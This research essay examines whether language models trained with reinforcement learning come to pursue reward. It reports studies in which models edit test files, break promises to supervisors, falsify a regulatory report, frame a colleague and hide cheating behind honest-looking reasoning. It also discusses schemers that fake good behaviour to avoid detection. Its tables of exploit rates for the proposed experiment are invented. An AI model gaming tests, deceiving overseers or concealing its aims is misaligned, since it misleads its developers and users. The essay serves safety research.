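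Researchers can count instances of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as endorsing a user's false belief and treats both the number of samples and the strength of training as optimization pressure. In an experiment from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), two forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased during reinforcement learning, but a third, repeating a user's mistakes, showed no clear trend, a difference that a single quality score would have hidden.

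Experimenters also need to measure failures before the training in question starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked three families of open models through successive stages of training. On one measure, preference training reduced sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by only 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. On another measure, preference training raised sycophancy by 7.2 points in Tülu 3, but most of the total increase had come earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. An experimenter who tested only the finished models might have blamed the preference reward for sycophancy that was mostly there already.

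With such a count, experimenters could vary pressure and payoff separately. For example, they could add a bonus or a penalty for long answers, train a policy at each setting, and compare the share of overlong answers at the same KL divergence. If that share rose with the bonus, the payoff would be responsible. If it rose with further training but not with the bonus, the effect would come from pressure alone.

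## If a failure grows with its reward, does the model want the reward?

A failure that grows with its reward is probably a product of that reward, but the model need not want the reward, because training can make a behaviour more common even in a model that can't know what earns the reward. A better test is to change what the model believes its grader rewards, after training, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In one test of this kind, an OpenAI model followed its grader far more closely late in training than early on. Other experiments found failures that became more common without earning any reward themselves, so a failure that doesn't respond to its reward isn't necessarily a malfunction.

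### Malfunction, habit or pursuit

Suppose a coding model trained with reinforcement learning edits its tests. The failure may be a malfunction unrelated to its reward, such as a mistake by a model that lacks the skill for the task. It may be a habit that reward made more likely in situations like those in training. Or the model may be pursuing reward, meaning that it has some idea of what its grader rewards, acts on that idea and finds new ways to score.

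| Explanation | If the exploit earns more during training | If the finished model comes to believe in a new payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | No change | No change |
| Habit | More exploiting | Little change, even if the exploit no longer pays |
| Pursuit | More exploiting | A shift to whatever the model thinks pays best, including actions that training never rewarded |

A failure should grow with its training reward whether the model has formed a habit or is pursuing the reward, so we cannot use a training slope to distinguish the two. Prime Intellect's models learned to write "silver", and Lyu and colleagues' policy learned to answer with a lone opening brace, because a scorer rewarded those responses. Nobody would call either behavior a misaligned aim, and Prime Intellect's models could hardly have aimed at a score that the prompt never mentioned.

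A failure that grows with its reward could still be a malfunction. Large or noisy rewards can damage a model, as random rewards did in Wang's household tasks, and a failure caused by that damage might also grow with the size of the reward.

Only a model that pursues reward can clearly be expected to respond to a new payoff after training, and only if it believes the payoff is real. Stating a stake in the prompt is a poor test of this, because the model may doubt the stake or react to its wording.

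### The case that reward does not become the aim

Researchers disagree about whether training tends to make models pursue reward. The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, lists both possibilities: a model might end up with the goal of scoring highly, or with goals that correlated with reward in training but don't maximise it in new settings.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that the first outcome is not the default. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a robot might get reward for putting trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about recognising and grasping trash. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward, it has no particular motive to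 press it, because training has never reinforced thoughts about reward. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would gradually train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

A common reply is that training selects for high reward and should therefore select for models that seek it. Turner answers that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that most people's main goal is to pass on their genes, because evolution selected humans for doing so. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then seeking reward, the goal or red objects scores equally well.

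The disagreement depends largely on what a model is thinking about when it earns reward. Turner accepts that if an agent already acts for the sake of reward, training would reinforce that tendency. He also notes that a wide range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since those thoughts are useful in every task, and that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models.

That last gap matters for current systems because language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before it begins, and some of them reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out such reasoning. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training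 episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Turner's own account predicts that training will strengthen such thoughts if they lead to rewarded actions.

### The case that training can produce reward-seekers

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the same mechanism but reach a less reassuring conclusion. They treat a model as a collection of patterns that influence its actions, and a pattern gains influence when the actions it promotes earn reward. In their example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A model that wants only to pass correct tests earns less than it could by also passing faulty tests and pleasing the reward model.

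They describe three kinds of model that could earn the maximum:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something else, such as power in the long run, and earns reward so that training will preserve its influence.
- A patchwork of narrower motives covers every situation that comes up in training, with one motive for passing tests, another for pleasing the reward model, and so on.

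All three could behave identically in training. The main point of *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up post, is that they could still behave very differently once in use.

The argument for reward-seeking is that models meet unfamiliar tasks in training, where none of their habits fit. If a model can work out what the grader will reward, a general tendency to seek reward earns a high score at once, and training reinforces that tendency. This happens more often when the tasks are more varied. But a developer may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a separate motive for each would be enough. Narrow habits are also faster than reasoning about reward each time.

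Real training also stops well short of the maximum, so a model's starting tendencies still matter. Mallen and Shlegeris say that many current models probably finish training without trying some of the exploits that would have earned reward. On the other side, they point to an argument discussed by Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examined whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power. The argument is that far more possible long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are ways to want reward itself. It is hard to say how much weight this count deserves, since training doesn't pick goals at random.

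In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, the developer credibly offers high reward for a harmful or useless action. A reward-seeker would take the offer, even knowing that the developer will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer, which wants to keep its influence, would refuse so that it isn't discovered. A model can therefore turn down a reward it believes is real and still have a dangerous aim.

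### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether models pursue reward. They had also tried stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, with confusing results. Two models sided with the users, but for different reasons. One thought graders would reward that choice, while GPT-5.5 had decided that the conflict was a test.

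They therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy wrote more comprehensions than the second, the model was following what the grader rewarded over what users preferred.

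The conflict with users is essential because a model that learns only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing and follow the grader to help them. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, except that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

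They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew over training. Its preferences between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

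The result was clearer in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
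| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a task that tempted it to falsify a regulatory report.

Learning to exploit tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the documents about comprehensions and loops. In GPT-OSS, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the model that had learned to cheat. In Kimi, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests would not make a model change its Python style to suit a grader, so this is good evidence for some degree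 of pursuit, at least in GPT-OSS.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the documents had side effects. Both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But this cannot easily explain why the gap grew across checkpoints that received the same documents. The absence of a gap would have been harder to interpret, because models could sometimes state the new facts when asked but failed to recall them during a task.

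Højmark and colleagues also varied which behaviour the grader rewarded, rather than the size of the reward. Their results show that some models respond to what they believe the grader prefers, but not whether a larger reward would change their behaviour more. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

### The right reward and the wrong aim

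A model can also learn the wrong aim from a reward that contains no loophole. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

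They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one training rewarded. Training reinforced running right because it had always led to the coin. The agent then ran past the coin, its only source of reward in training, so it was not pursuing reward.

Changing the training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin's position was random. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

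A wrong aim can be more persistent than this. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they became plentiful, the agents still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

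If experimenters varied the size of the reward, these failures would probably occur at about the same rate. Raising the coin's reward from 10 to 100 would not help the agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level while the two always coincided. Experimenters also could not vary the reward for running past the coin, because that never happened in training. The failure changed when the agent got evidence about whether the reward depended on the coin or the end of the level.

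### Cheating learned from honest answers

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) that cheating can increase even when every training example is honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests in the prompt, including one that was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case. When the researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model cheated 28% of the time.

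They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest solutions. They checked many of the remaining examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that an automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating from the training prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. When they left the instruction in, cheating fell.

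The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the examples included a mention of the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. In one example, while writing a function to find the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed a faulty test, considered working around it, and then wrote the correct function. Training on that example reinforces both writing the correct function and thinking about a workaround. Because the instruction was deleted, the model learns to think this way without being asked.

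The data might also have carried hidden traces of the original model's habits. This is called subliminal learning, and it is strongest between copies of the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, but the drop was smaller than when the instruction stayed in the prompt. Since the effect carried over to different models, hidden traces cannot explain all of it.

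The researchers left out an obvious control. They did not train a model on the answers alone, without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on selected responses rather than reinforcement learning, and Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. But it shows that a failure can grow even when the failure itself earns no reward. An experimenter who looked only at rewarded answers would find no reward for cheating and might wrongly conclude that the increase was a malfunction.

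### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Cheating also spreads to tasks that did not reward it. Khalifa and colleagues' models, for example, went on to cheat on ordinary programming problems. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the spread can go much further. According to a summary of that work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's production coding environments also sabotaged work in some unrelated tests and cooperated with malicious users in others. Researchers call such a broad change emergent misalignment.

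Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with open models. They trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems that could be passed with three exploits, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the exploits, but the models had first been trained on about 70,000 invented documents about them.

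Cheating was easy to reproduce, but broader misalignment was not. After training on documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the results for two runs of each Olmo model.

| Model | Overall misalignment score | Rate in a test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

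To see how much of this came from cheating, Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned when it had learned to cheat. The evidence was weaker for Olmo 7B, because the version that could not cheat also became somewhat misaligned. The documents alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning.

Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov found almost no broader misalignment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They used no documents, so GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 had to discover the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and once replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on almost all of Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, before and after training.

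Pursuit of reward does not explain these findings particularly well, because the Olmo models gained nothing obvious by framing a colleague. A change in the character the model plays seems a better explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Models that find exploits on their own may never make that connection.

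Their models cheated more in some unfamiliar environments than in others. In one, GPT-OSS was supposed to speed up a calculation. The researchers expected it to obtain more processors than it was allowed, but it found other exploits, mainly doing the calculation before the timer started. In a maze task, the model could have exploited a file containing the reward function, but it seldom looked for it. The few times it found the file, it used it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but not a strong drive for reward.

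A difference between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in another GPT-OSS model trained to cheat. The documents described what the grader rewarded, so the model only had to act on that information, whereas in the maze it had to search for the reward. A model may readily follow a reward it knows about but make little effort to discover new ones. If so, models can pursue reward to different degrees, and an experiment should measure how a model responds to known rewards separately from how much it searches for new ones.

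Prompting also had little lasting effect on behavior that training rewarded. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a warning that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating dropped for a while, then recovered as training continued to reward it. The warning never appeared in the models' reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives. When Golechha and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, some models learned to cheat while describing an honest attempt in their reasoning. An experiment on motives should therefore rely mainly on what models do when incentives change.

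### Crossing training payoffs with believed payoffs

No experiment described so far varies both the exploit's reward in training and the reward the trained model believes is at stake. Varying both could distinguish malfunction, habit and pursuit much better than varying only one.

An experiment could use programming problems where the model can edit the tests. An honest solution would always earn 1, and a successful edit would earn 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 2, depending on the run. The experimenters would train models at each payoff with GRPO, which normalizes rewards, and with Dr. GRPO, which preserves differences in reward size. Ten random seeds for each combination would give 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 trained models.

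All 80 runs should start from the same model, fine-tuned so that about 2% of its responses edit the tests. With 256 responses per step, about five would then edit the tests from the first step. The problems should range from ones the model almost never solves to ones it nearly always solves. If there were no honest solutions to compete with the exploit, it might spread about equally fast with a reward of 0.25 as with a reward of 2, even under Dr. GRPO.

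After training, the experimenters make four copies of each model and fine-tune them on documents about a new grader. Each copy's documents give a different reward for editing tests (0, 0.25, 0.75 or 2). All the documents also state that users want honest solutions, so that a wish to help users cannot explain a rise in cheating. This requires 320 fine-tuned copies, which is large but not unreasonable, since Højmark and colleagues trained 144 for the coding-style tests on o3 alone. Before counting any exploits, the experimenters ask each copy what reward the new grader gives for editing tests, to check that it learned the value. They then test the copies without giving any further reward.

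The table gives invented exploit rates for the lowest and highest payoffs, to show the pattern that each explanation predicts under Dr. GRPO.

| Explanation | Training paid 0, model believes 0 | Training paid 0, model believes 2 | Training paid 2, model believes 0 | Training paid 2, model believes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Habit | 1% | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Pursuit learned along with the exploit | 1% | 1% | 5% | 90% |
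| Pursuit present before this training | 1% | 60% | 5% | 90% |

If cheating is a habit, its rate depends on how training rewarded it, regardless of the new grader. If the model is pursuing reward, the rate depends on the new grader, and a comparison with models that were never rewarded for cheating in training shows where the pursuit came from. Real models would probably show a mixture. For example, rates of 40% and 90% in the last two columns would suggest a strong habit and some pursuit.

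The intermediate payoffs make the test more precise. A model that pursues only reward should cheat whenever the believed payoff exceeds its chance of solving the problem honestly, assuming the edit always works. At a believed payoff of 0.25, it should cheat on problems it solves 10% of the time but not on those it solves half the time. At 0.75, it should cheat on both but still solve the problems on which it succeeds 90% of the time. At 2, it should always cheat. A habit of cheating would not vary with the believed payoff in this way. The prediction assumes the model can estimate its own chances, so a rougher version of this pattern would still be evidence that the model pursues reward.

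A cue might also trigger the habit, so that the model edits the tests whenever the text emphasises that tests decide the score. To guard against this, the experimenters should repeat the second stage with an exploit that was impossible in training. If the model uses the new exploit when it believes that doing so will be rewarded, a habit of editing tests cannot be the reason. Some problems should not mention the loophole, to measure whether the model searches for one.

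The number of seeds matters most for comparisons between training payoffs. If final exploit rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten seeds has a standard error of about 9 points. With three seeds per group, the standard error is about 16 points, and researchers could easily miss a real difference of 20 points. Comparisons between beliefs are more precise because they use copies of the same trained model.

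### Why a flat result is weak evidence of malfunction

If the exploit rate is the same at every training payoff under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, normalization is the likely explanation. If it is the same under both, the experimenters should check that every run contained enough rewarded exploits and that the rate wasn't already near its maximum.

Even if a flat result passes these checks, training may still have caused the failure in a way that changing the failure's own reward would not reveal. The failure may come from an aim, such as running to the end of the level in CoinRun, that training reinforced by rewarding something else. It may also come from reasoning that training reinforced alongside honest answers, or it may have spread from another task that rewarded cheating.

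The case for a malfunction would be stronger if the experiment included a behaviour known to follow reward. The experimenters could add a small bonus for a harmless word to the same runs, vary its size, and make sure the word starts out about as common as the failure. If the word spread faster with a larger bonus while the failure stayed at its starting rate, that would show that differences in reward could change behaviour in this training. If neither changed, the flat result would be better evidence about the training set-up than about the failure.
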